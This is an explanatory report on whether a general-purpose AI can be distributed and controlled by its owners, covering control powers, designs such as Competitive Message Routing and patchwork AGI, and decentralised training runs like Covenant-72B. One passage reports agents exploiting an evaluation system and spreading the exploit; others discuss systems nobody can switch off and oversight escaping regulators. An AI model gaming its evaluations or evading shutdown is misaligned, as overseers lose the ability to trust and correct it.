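# Can a General-Purpose AI Be a Distributed Service Controlled by Its Owners?

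## What does it mean for an AI to be distributed and controlled by its owners?

A distributed AI is a system whose parts run on many computers in different places. In its most ambitious version, each part belongs to a different person or organisation, and nobody governs the whole. Most people who use AI today instead use systems such as ChatGPT or Claude, where one company trains the model, runs it and sets the terms of use. Researchers have sketched alternatives for decades, and since about the start of 2024 a group of startups has been training models on computers spread across continents. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe the movement's aim as building collectively owned, open models that can rival the products of the largest firms. They also describe the fear that nobody could switch such a system off.

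### How developers make and run a model

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. It consists largely of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of units that loosely resemble neurons, and together the weights determine how the model responds to a user's request. Developers set the weights by training the model on examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights after each error to make the model slightly more accurate.

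Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the development of general-purpose AI into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After pre-training, developers train the model further for particular uses, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Finally, they build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and access to the web.

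Inference means running a trained model on a new input, which ordinarily doesn't change the weights. To keep a system current, developers either give the model a smaller amount of extra training, called fine-tuning, or leave the weights alone and connect the model to a database of recent facts. An owner can remove a fact from the database by deleting its entry, but can't delete what the model learned from one document in the same way, because training spreads it over a great many weights.

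### The layers that can have separate owners

A working AI service has at least six layers, and each could have a different owner. The data are the texts, images and records that a model trains on or looks things up in. The weights are the trained model itself. The computing hardware is the chips and the machines that hold them, and a node is a computer on the network that hosts part of the system. Routing is the choice of which model or database gets each request when a system has several. Components with different owners also need a protocol, the shared rules for finding, messaging, checking and paying one another, much as mail servers share rules for passing on email. The interface is the app or web page where a person types a question and reads the reply.

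Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, divides the layers slightly differently, replacing routing, protocol and interface with energy and the field's benchmarks and shared tools. The paper's warning that opening a single layer does little also applies here. If anyone may download the weights, but people must run them on a few firms' chips and cannot inspect the training data, the distribution of power barely changes.

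### Location, ownership and decision

Arguments about decentralised AI often conflate where the computation happens, who owns the parts, and who can decide what the system does. FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, a reprint of a 2017 essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, shows that where a system's machines are located does not determine who owns them. A content delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages close to their readers, runs on machines in many places, all controlled by one company. BitTorrent, the file-sharing protocol, also runs on machines in many places, but no company is in charge of it.

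Owning a machine also doesn't guarantee control over what it does, though this gap is less visible. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) considers an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, running on a laptop powerful enough not to need a data centre. The user owns the laptop, but the vendor still controls the agent because it wrote the agent's permissions and can revise them. People who own no nodes can also decide what every node does. The essay that FEE reprinted points out that blockchain nodes with independent owners may all run the same program, so a bug in that program, or a corrupt team behind it, affects every node.

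The internet's history shows the same pattern, according to Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a 2023 document for the engineers who write internet protocols. Nottingham considers a function centralised when one entity or a small group has the exclusive ability to observe, capture, control or extract rent from it. By that test, efforts to decentralise often just move central control into governance, shared code or some supporting function. For example, anyone may run a mail server, but the fight against spam has made this so laborious that many people hand the job to large providers, and a small server has little recourse when a large one classes its messages as unwanted. The large provider has become a control point, a place where one party can admit, block, change or stop what others do, and counting the owners of mail servers would not reveal this.

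### Four powers

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. When a system has many owners, control means being able to change it, stop it and, just as importantly, delete something from it and exclude others.

The power to change an AI ranges from editing one line of a database to retraining a model from scratch, and having the weights gives an owner only part of that power. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on building a fully open search agent, an organisation that has someone else's weights can continue training the model. But it cannot rebuild the model with a different data mixture, training objective or architecture unless the original developer has also released the materials and recipes.

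Stopping means ending inference or training. The owner of a node can always switch that node off, but whether anything else stops depends on whether other nodes can take over its work. In the peer-to-peer designs that Kryś and colleagues describe, computers coordinate directly with one another, and if one is lost, the rest reorganise, continue the training run and take in replacements. The run therefore continues whether a computer loses power or its owner switches it off to try to end the run.

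Deletion can be local, when one owner removes an item from their own components, or global, when the item disappears from every component that holds it. Exclusion means turning people away, as users or as contributors. A permissionless system gives up much of this power by design, since anyone who follows the protocol may join without approval. This openness lets one party easily pose as many to sway a collective decision, which is known as a Sybil attack. Nottingham counts such attacks as a major concern for permissionless protocols.

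"Controlled by its owners" is ambiguous. It may mean that each owner controls a part, which is easy to arrange but can leave nobody in control of the whole. Or it may mean that the owners jointly control the whole, which requires a procedure for making decisions and a way to enforce them on machines whose owners voted against them. Owners who lose a vote may prefer to fork the system, which means copying it and continuing separately under different rules. But maintaining a fork can be too expensive, even when the software is open source.

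### Five arrangements

In the familiar case, one company runs the AI as a service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts itself: monitor and limit usage, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The company can even delete what the model has learned, if necessary by withdrawing it and training another. Users can leave, but Stanger thinks this freedom currently means little because they cannot take the history and corrections they have built up with one firm's system to a competitor.

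The same company may spread its service over many sites. xAI trained Grok 3 at one site, while OpenAI combined several data centres to train GPT-4.5, a method Kryś and colleagues call distributed training. Companies use this method because enough electricity for the largest training runs is hard to find in a single location. By 2025 these runs drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. One entity still coordinates everything, so the company keeps all four powers.

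When a model has open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify, each user gains these powers over their own copy, within the limit on rebuilding, and the developer loses them over that copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but the sites cannot remove copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the remaining control lies mainly with distribution platforms and the firms that put the model to use, which can still check customers' identities and monitor usage. Hardware also limits users, since serving a large model to many people takes specialised chips that most of them cannot afford. Users also run separate AIs rather than sharing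 control of one system, so one user's decisions don't affect anyone else's copy.

In decentralised training, many owners contribute their computers to train a single model. Typically each computer or cluster keeps a copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and from time to time sends in its changes, which the group averages into one new set of weights. The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about ten billion weights over the ordinary internet by the end of 2024. Kryś and colleagues point out that such a run can still have a centre in two forms: a server through which all the updates pass, or an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. No training protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote in mid-2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if one does, regulators will have no single point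 of control. Contributors can withdraw a computer, but they have no simple way to withdraw what it has already contributed, because averaging has blended its changes into the shared weights.

The group's control over the finished model depends largely on what it does with the weights. If it publishes them, the model becomes open-weight, and any joint control over its use ends with the first outside download. It could instead leave the weights in pieces, or shards, on different owners' nodes, so that the model answers only when enough owners cooperate. The technology for this exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists Petals and Bittensor among the networks that split a single request across untrusted computers in different places.

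Separately owned specialist components can form a network without sharing weights. One owner might offer a database of court judgments, another a translation model, and another an agent that plans journeys, with a protocol that lets them work together on a request. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab propose a network of this kind. Hospitals are a leading example because they hold valuable records that they cannot simply hand over. The researchers base the design on the web, where anyone who follows the standards can put up a site, and where large firms help but are not indispensable. They also want the network to route requests without a central coordinator. They criticise federated learning, a method for training one model on data that stay with their owners, because it usually depends on a central server. They concede that new centres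 can emerge anyway, as exchanges did in cryptocurrency.

The FEE version of Buterin's essay provides a test that distinguishes a joint model from a network of specialists, which is whether both halves would still work if the system and its users were split in two. The network would lose some skills but keep working, while a model divided into shards would fail on both sides unless each side happened to hold a full set. People who depend on one indivisible thing also find it harder to settle a dispute by letting each side do as it likes, so the owners of a joint model need agreement far more than the owners of specialist components do.

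| Arrangement | Who can change it | Who can stop it | Who can delete from it | Who can exclude others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's service | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| One company's service over many sites | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Open weights run by users | Each user, for one copy | Each user, for one copy | Each user, for one copy | Each user, from one copy; nobody, from the published weights |
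| Model trained jointly by many owners | A coordinator, or the contributors under agreed rules | A coordinator, if there is one; otherwise owners can only withdraw their nodes | No contributor alone, once training has absorbed the item | A coordinator; nobody, if the run is permissionless |
| Network of specialist components | Each owner, for one component; the protocol's maintainers, for the shared rules | Each owner, for one component | Each owner, for one component | Each owner, from one component; routers and interfaces, by passing a component over |

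### A false statement with three sources

Suppose a man who needs his roof repaired asks a network of specialist components about a local builder. Three components handle the question, and their owners have never met. A database returns old news items and court reports, a language model summarises them, and an agent merges the summary with other material and writes the reply. The reply falsely states that the builder has a conviction for fraud, so the man hires somebody else and warns his neighbours.

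The error could have entered at any step. The database may hold a report about another woman with the same name, the model may have turned an acquittal into a conviction, or the agent may have combined two true statements into a false one. Each owner can inspect and change one component, and each can say with some justification that its component worked as usual. Singh and colleagues list this "lack of traceability" among the risks of their own proposal, since it becomes less clear where the fault lies without a central authority.

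The builder owns nothing in the network, holds none of the four powers, and may never learn who does. Correcting the reply one man received would not help her much, because the next person who asks may get an answer from three other components, one of which has kept a copy of the original reply. That leaves the question of who could correct the statement.

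## What designs have been proposed?

Whether anyone could correct the false statement about the builder depends on how the network passes messages, chooses between conflicting answers and rewards the owners who supply them. Competitive Message Routing (CMR), which Matt Mahoney proposed in 2008, is the design closest to an AI run entirely by its owners. Mahoney, a computer scientist known for work on text compression, intended it as a way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any task people routinely do.

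### A market for messages

In July 2011 Mahoney explained the design to other AGI enthusiasts on a mailing list. It would look to users like an email program without a "to" box. The user types a question or a remark, and the program posts it to a public pool. The message then goes to any person or machine for which it is likely to be relevant. The program also shows the user other people's messages, ranked by how relevant it guesses they are based on the user's earlier posts.

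This interface relies on a network of peers, programs that run on their owners' computers and exchange messages in ordinary language. A peer can write messages, collect them for a user, route them to other peers, or do all three. Every message carries a timestamp and a digital signature. The signature lets a recipient check that the message came from the holder of a particular cryptographic key and that nobody has altered it.

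A peer discards a message if it is a duplicate or if the peer's own name is already on the list of senders, so that messages don't circulate forever. Otherwise, it ranks the message and decides whether to store it and pass it on. To choose the next recipients, the peer compares the message with earlier ones from its neighbours using mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one message from another. A question about slates shares more information with a roofer's posts than with an opera critic's. As neighbours send a peer more of what it handles well, it becomes a specialist. Similar messages compress well, so they take up less space, which is part of why peers would keep data instead of deleting it. Together the peers form an index of where knowledge is held, and each stores only the part that covers its own topic and the peers with similar topics.

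Owners earn money by selling advertising in the form of preferential ranking. When a peer supplies useful information, it gains a reputation, other peers rank its messages higher, and its owner can charge more for a good position. An owner might route messages for free for a while to build that reputation. Trust also passes along chains, so if you trust X, and X vouches for Y, you have some reason to trust Y. Mahoney expected a hostile network in which some peers would break the rules, and he relied on signatures to make misbehaviour count against the signer.

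This would help the builder a little because she could find out which key signed the false report, which may be impossible in the network that Singh and colleagues propose. But a key need not identify a person, and an owner who has ruined one key's reputation can create another key. The new key starts with no reputation, unless the owner mounts a Sybil attack by creating many keys and using them to vouch for one another.

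Each owner decides what their peer stores, how it ranks messages and when to switch it off, and nobody can change or stop another owner's peer. The exception to this individual control is the protocol, the set of rules all peers share. Mahoney wanted to settle it before anything else, because once people used the software "we are stuck with it". He compared the job to writing the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the web's basic standards, which took one person six weeks, while everyone else built the web itself. A few authors would therefore fix the shared rules before the network had any owners to consult. P2P Foundation's *P2P AGI*, a wiki entry by advocates of peer-to-peer organisation, classes the proposal as a distributed design tied to a system of small-scale private property.

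### How far a message travels

Mahoney argued that a message would reach every peer even if each peer sent copies to two others picked at random. This would take O(log n) time, where n is the number of peers, so doubling the size of the network would add only about one round of sending. One peer informs two, those two inform four, and the thirtieth round produces 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, new copies.

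The doubling assumes that no copy lands on a peer that already has the message, which is nearly true at the start and badly wrong towards the end. Suppose that each peer forwards a message only once, when it first arrives, as the rule about discarding duplicates implies. Let x be the share of peers that eventually receive it. Those peers send 2xn copies in all, and each copy misses any given peer with probability 1 − 1/n. The chance that every copy misses that peer is then about e^(−2x). This has to equal the share of peers left out, 1 − x, so

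x = 1 − e^(−2x).

The solution is about 0.80. In a network of a billion peers, some 200 million would never receive the message, however long they waited.

The claim does hold if every peer that has the message keeps sending two new copies in every round. The number of informed peers then roughly triples each round at first, and in the last rounds the number still uninformed shrinks by a factor of about seven per round. Reaching a billion peers again takes around 30 rounds, and peers could use the timestamps to decide when to stop. This requires about 22 billion copies, compared with 1.6 billion when each peer forwards once. Forwarding once to more recipients saves very little, because reaching practically everyone takes about 21 copies per peer, although three per peer reach 94% of the network.

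Random forwarding misses one peer in five, which hardly matters for many messages. A question about roof repairs only has to reach one peer that knows about roofs, and if ten do, random forwarding will miss all ten about once in eight million attempts. But a correction has to reach every peer that holds the error, and a fifth of them would not get it.

Broadcasting every message to every peer would be impractical at this scale. If a billion users each posted one message a day, each peer would have to process about 11,600 messages a second, not counting duplicates. Mahoney accepted that simple copying would stop working as the network grew and that peers would then have to specialise. CMR therefore depends on targeted routing, and the O(log n) figure doesn't measure how well that works. The evidence for targeted routing came from computer simulations in Mahoney's 1998 master's thesis, which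 differ greatly from a network with real owners, real money and people trying to cheat.

### The objection about large intermediaries

Abram Demski, another member of the mailing list, asked what CMR would add to the existing internet. Mahoney replied that people should be able to ask for what they want without remembering which website or application provides it, and that a few companies such as Google and Microsoft should not control which parts of the internet people see. Demski could not see how the protocol would prevent such control. In his own sketch of such a network, users sent most of their messages to "mixers", intermediaries that work out where a message should go, and large organisations ran most of the mixers. He granted that owners would have an incentive to connect people with shared interests, but existing social networks had the same incentive.

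Mahoney answered that the content of the web was already distributed and only the indexing was centralised. A large search engine beats a small one because it can store more of the web and update its copy faster. CMR would remove that advantage by making all messages available to all peers and by giving each message several routes to the right expert, so nobody could block a message by controlling a few peers. Large companies would still have higher reputations. When Demski asked how the system would encourage small players, Mahoney said only that anyone could join, as anyone can start a website or a blog.

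Demski's objection still holds, because reputation can produce dominance just as exclusive access to data can, and reputation is what owners sell in CMR. The best-known peers would earn the most, and their owners could spend the money on better ranking, which would raise the peers' reputations further. Few blogs find many readers, even though anyone can start one, and Nottingham describes how email drifted towards large providers despite being a permissionless protocol. Mahoney himself illustrated his trust network by saying that people already trust big websites and the links on them.

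Reputation may also fail as a filter for quality. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind's mathematics agents shared a public board, private messages and a library of successful submissions. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system. The exploit counted as a success by the official measure, so it entered the library. It spread from there and later through messages, and a group of agents adopted it. Other agents then challenged it through the same channels, without outside intervention.

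### Minds assembled from other people's servers

Seven years before CMR, Mark Humphrys of Dublin City University designed the World-Wide-Mind, a network for researchers to combine their programs. *Distributing a Mind on the Internet* (Humphrys, 2001) starts from the premise that AI may be too big a project for any single laboratory. Humphrys also expected that researchers would never agree on how to divide the work, so the World-Wide-Mind accepts components that overlap, duplicate one another and conflict.

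It has three main kinds of server. A world server runs a simulated world and a body in it, and reports the current state. A mind server receives that state and suggests an action. An Action Selection server queries several mind servers and returns a single winning action. It behaves like a mind server to any program that calls it, so people can nest "societies" of minds inside larger ones. The user's software repeatedly fetches the state from the world server, sends it to the top mind server, passes the resulting action back to the world server, and reports the new state to the mind server.

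If the mind servers sent only their preferred actions, the Action Selection server could do little more than pick the most popular one. In Humphrys's scheme they also send numbers. Mind i has a value Q_i(x, a) for each action in each state, and a weight W_i for how much it stands to lose if another mind's action wins:

W_i = Q_i(x, a_i) − Q_i(x, a),

where a_i is the action it suggested and a is the one that wins. Suppose that one mind steers a simulated animal towards food and another steers it away from predators, and a predator is close. The food mind rates eating at 6 and fleeing at 5, so it stands to lose 1. The safety mind rates fleeing at 9 and eating at 0, so it stands to lose 9. A vote would be a tie, but the weights favour fleeing.

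Humphrys describes the weight as what a mind is willing to "pay" to win. Unless someone collects the payment, an owner can win every contest by reporting an enormous loss. Companies competing for customers would have plenty of reason to do that, unlike researchers comparing experiments.

In *The World-Wide-Mind* (Humphrys, 2001), each author keeps their mind on their own server and never has to make its internals public. Other people can use the mind without consulting the author, and they can change how it behaves by writing a wrapper, a small program that handles some inputs differently and passes the rest to the original. Both versions remain available, so people who disagree about how a mind should behave seldom have to reach a decision together. Whoever assembles a society of minds chooses its Action Selection server, which is its control point, but has no say over anyone else's society.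 Authors keep one power over other people's societies, because switching off a server removes it from every society that uses it. Humphrys wanted designs that could survive such losses, and likened broken links to brain damage. He also thought that nobody would need to understand the whole system, as long as each link made sense to the person who set it up.

### General intelligence as a set of services

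Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was less concerned with who would own the parts when he proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In CAIS, general ability belongs to a growing collection of services, each of which performs some kind of task, such as translating a text or designing a machine. He offered this as an alternative to picturing very advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals, which he thought was a mistake researchers had made. One of the services develops new services. When the collection can't handle a request, AI development tools build something that can, guided by people's goals and by models of what people approve of. Software would match requests with services by placing both in one mathematical space and looking for the nearest fit, a more general version of what CMR's peers do with messages.

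Drexler argued that such a system could reach superintelligent performance without any program rewriting itself, because automated research and development spread over many systems would produce the improvement. He also argued that competing services do not form a single agent with one set of aims, even if each behaves like an agent, and that competition lets some services check others. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after months of conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important but is sceptical about many of the conclusions.

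CAIS divides work among many services, but one company could own them all, including the service that makes the others. Drexler even recommended centralised learning where it helps. A fleet of self-driving vehicles, for example, can pool what all its cars encounter, so that no car has to learn everything for itself. But this gives whoever holds the pooled data a good deal of power over the cars. The checks Drexler hoped for would presumably work better if each service and the service inspecting it had different owners.

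### A marketplace and a shared memory

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces Goertzel as the founder of SingularityNET and the designer of the OpenCog AI framework. He has worked on both a way for AI programs to think together and SingularityNET, a market for separately owned services. An owner registers a service with a description and a price. A customer finds it in the registry, commits a payment in the network's tokens and sends the job to the owner's own server, and the owner collects the payment. The registry and the payments rely on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Services can also buy from one another, so a program that summarises foreign news might pay another to translate it first.

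OpenCog Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, connects the components more closely. Neural networks, logical reasoners and other programs read from and write to one store of knowledge, the Atomspace, which can span many machines. A neural network might label the objects in a photograph, and a reasoner might combine the labels with stored facts and add its conclusion to the store for other programs to use. Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, keeps the programs in the store as well, so they can examine and modify one another.

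The two architectures give owners different powers. In the marketplace, an owner who distrusts a service can stop calling it, while the maintainers of the registry and the payment software look after the shared rules. In a common store, if one component writes a false entry about a builder, all the others reason from it. If the store has many owners, they need rules about who may write, correct and remove entries, and someone to enforce them. An owner who dislikes the rules might fork the system. Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes using cryptography to make forking difficult.

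### General ability that nobody planned

A distributed AGI may emerge without anyone designing it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general ability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper cites Drexler and Goertzel, among others, as predecessors, but focuses on what happens if such a network forms on its own and people are slow to notice.

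One proposed example is a financial report that no single agent can produce. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a summary. If the four agents have different owners, A's owner has the most influence over the result, because that owner chooses the other agents and can replace any of them, but cannot change how they work inside.

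Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to lead in this direction. Using the best available model for every task is expensive, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers respond by building specialised agents. Shared protocols then let the agents find one another and trade. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for example, connects AI systems to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents delegate work to each other. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains costly, but if the cost falls to almost nothing, it may grow quickly, and a better orchestrator could raise its abilities suddenly.

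The network might not need an orchestrator if agents can look up others in a directory and borrow or buy their skills. People could take part too. If they did only narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI. It may not be clear when patchwork AGI has arrived, so they suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can, over a wide enough range of subjects. Their first proposed safeguard is to run the agents' markets in controlled environments, separate from the open internet.

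*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models workers and AI agents with different skills and finds that a well-sorted team can do more than any member could alone. But the model treats coordination as a separate capability, and the paper reports that OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents on open mathematical problems still find it hard to make them cooperate. In training, the agents readily fall into working separately instead of dividing the labour.

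A patchwork also adds more when single agents have more gaps in their skills. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, which they saw as one sign of these gaps. As single agents learn to handle longer tasks, a patchwork has fewer gaps to fill, though it may still be cheaper or have access to more data and tools.

### Market, commons or no designer

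All of these designs send each piece of work to whichever component seems best suited to it, and nearly all tolerate components that overlap and compete. CMR and the World-Wide-Mind go furthest in avoiding joint decisions. An owner or user who objects to a component can rank it lower, override it or stop calling it without affecting anyone else.

The builder would have to correct the error differently in each design. CMR and SingularityNET are markets. Under CMR her correction would have to outrank the false report, and she and the report's author might both have to pay for their positions. The World-Wide-Mind is closer to a commons, a resource that many people use and add to, because researchers offer their servers for others to build on. She could publish a wrapper that fixes the error, but only people who chose to use it would benefit. Hyperon's shared memory could also work as a commons,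 and one edit might correct the entry for everyone if somebody had the right to make it. In a CAIS system under one company, she could complain to the company, much as she could today. If a patchwork AGI formed by itself, nobody would be in charge of complaints, and perhaps nobody would know that its agents formed a system.

### What language models changed

Mahoney expected people to build the specialists separately, which would take enormous amounts of human knowledge and computing power. He regarded matching messages to specialists as an unsolved AI problem and left the market to choose a method. The candidates ranged from Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, to text compression. Compression turned out to be closest to what worked, because developers train large language models to predict the next word, and a program that predicts text well can also compress it well.

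One general model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, so a service no longer needs thousands of hand-built specialists to be general. Such models also make a network like CMR much easier to build, because they can route a message written in ordinary language to the component that should answer it. An owner can now make a specialist by adding instructions, extra training, tools or private records to a general model. The resulting component may be worth calling because it has a hospital's archive or permission to book a flight, rather than a skill that other components lack.

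If many specialists share a base model, separate ownership also gives owners less control than it did in Mahoney's plan. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to pursue conflicting goals. But a developer that hosts the model can change or cut off every specialist built on it, whoever owns them. Owners can avoid this by running open weights, but they still depend on someone to train the next model. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts this with the 1970s, when computers were becoming smaller and more widespread. More intelligence now takes more computing power, data and electricity, so AI systems are growing larger and moving into bigger data centres.

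## Can such a system match centrally built models?

Owners who don't want to depend on a company for their next model could train one together over the internet. Enough chips exist, but until recently nobody knew how to keep chips in different places working on one large model. In 2026 two groups managed it with models of 8.6 billion and 72 billion weights, though neither model came close to the strongest of its time.

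### Why training over the internet is hard

Data parallelism is the simplest way to share the work. Every node holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of a batch of text. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The nodes average their gradients, update their copies identically and start the next batch. A gradient has one number for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model.

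Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights (researchers usually call them parameters). A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. If each number takes 32 bits and has to travel both up and down, one exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

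DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 63 million. With one exchange per batch, the run would need about 235,000 exchanges and take about 5,000 years. Each exchange would take less than ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million weights.

### Fewer and smaller exchanges

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which reduces the number of exchanges between nodes. Each node takes many "inner steps" on its own copy of the model before each round of averaging. The researchers found that nodes could take up to 500 inner steps per round with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, this alone would reduce 5,000 years to ten.

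The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which reduces quality more as the number of nodes grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the computing power. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a data centre to reach the same quality.

Nodes can also send less in each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a method called SparseLoCo, which transmits only the largest changes and saves the rest for later. Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round and θ_r the weights of node r after its inner steps. The node computes

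Δ_r = θ − θ_r

s_r = Q(Top-k(β e_r + Δ_r))

new e_r = β e_r + Δ_r − s_r

and the group then updates the shared weights:

new θ = θ − α × (average of all s_r).

Δ_r is the change from this round, and e_r is a running record of changes the node hasn't sent yet. Top-k picks the k largest entries, Q rounds them to a few bits, and s_r is what the node sends. The constant β, set to 0.95, shrinks old entries slightly, and α, which was 1 for most of the run, sets how far the shared weights move.

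The record e_r is called error feedback. Suppose that a weight should move by 0.3 every round, but the node sends only changes larger than 1. Without the record, the weight would never move. The record accumulates the unsent amount, which grows from 0.3 to 0.585, 0.856 and then 1.113, so the node sends the change in the fourth round. The amount is slightly less than the full 1.2 because of the fading.

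In the Covenant run, a node sent 64 values from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits per block instead of 131,072, or about 146 times fewer. The nodes also took 30 inner steps per round, and together the two savings cut traffic about 4,400-fold. With the same savings, the DeepSeek example would take a little over a year, although each node would also have to download every other node's update.

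### Splitting the layers among owners

These methods still require every node to hold the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes, and training needs additional memory. A good gaming card has only 24 or 32 gigabytes. The alternative is to split the model into stages of a few layers each and give each node one stage. The text enters at the first stage, each stage passes its intermediate results to the next, and the last stage measures the error. Corrections then travel back through the stages.

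Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *AGORA*, describe a system of this kind built by the company Pluralis Research. Their model represents each token by 5,120 numbers. Passing on a passage of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 671 megabits, or more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second, at every boundary between stages. To shrink this, they restrict what the layers can write. The matrix W that produces a layer's output has to take the form

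W = Z Uᵀ,

where U is a fixed matrix with about 51 columns that every stage knows. Any output is then a mixture of 51 fixed patterns, and a stage only has to send the 51 amounts. The next stage can rebuild the full 5,120 numbers exactly. This cuts the traffic about a hundredfold, at the price of a less flexible model.

Splitting by layers suits large models. Doubling the width of a model doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within them, so the nodes spend relatively less time waiting. Several nodes hold copies of each stage, and these copies must be kept synchronized. The Pluralis system averages 5% of their weights in the background every 20 steps, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

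Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, go further and train each block of layers on its own objective, then join the blocks afterwards. Their model's prediction error came within about 0.04 of the 1.32 that an ordinary model reached in the same set-up. However, the paper is short and comes from the company that makes the system, and the model is still far from a large general-purpose one.

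### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B in March 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Anyone could join the training run without approval, and at least 70 participants did over its whole course. The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency (Covenant AI has since left the network after a dispute). In each round, software tested the participants' updates on small samples of text and accepted updates from up to 20 nodes, with an average of 16.9.

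The nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model by Prime Intellect with only 10 billion weights, the figure was 82%.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on 2 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from law to physics, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 and LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6. Covenant-72B also scored slightly higher on one of two sets of school science questions, but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). After extra training to answer users, it scored 63.9 on school mathematics problems, compared with 52.2 for LLaMA-2's chat version and 79.0 for the chat version of K2, a model of similar size trained on a conventional cluster.

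The result shows that training over slow links on strangers' hardware need not ruin a large model. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023, almost three years earlier, and Covenant AI could use newer and better-filtered text, so the comparison somewhat overstates how good the training method is. *ImportAI 449* (2026) said that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

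Taking part was also too expensive for most people. Covenant AI expected each node to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the contributors as miners on home internet connections, which is hard to reconcile with that hardware.

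The reported connection speeds also don't seem to match the reported 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. By their compression figures, one node's update is about 16 gigabits, which would take over two minutes to upload, and downloading everyone else's would take at least eight minutes. The 70 seconds would fit if the limits were really in megabytes, which are eight times as large. The run may therefore provide little evidence about training over ordinary home connections.

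### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is much smaller but was trained on cheaper hardware. Pluralis trained it on 500 billion tokens of educational web text over 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Outsiders contributed 330 nodes over the run, up to about 60 at a time. More than half of the nodes had Nvidia's RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards, and most of the rest had workstation cards. A node needed 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, which a well-equipped enthusiast could provide.

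Training continued as nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around the 40,000th of 60,000 steps, many nodes left at once and the error rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate tests on a model of about a billion weights, learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed an averaging round, and recovered once the system removed the faulty nodes.

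The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the rated power of its chips, that was 63% of what a comparable model achieves on a cluster of H100s, Nvidia's earlier data-centre chips. But about 25 H100s in one room could have processed tokens just as fast, and the largest data centres hold the equivalent of 300,000 H100s.

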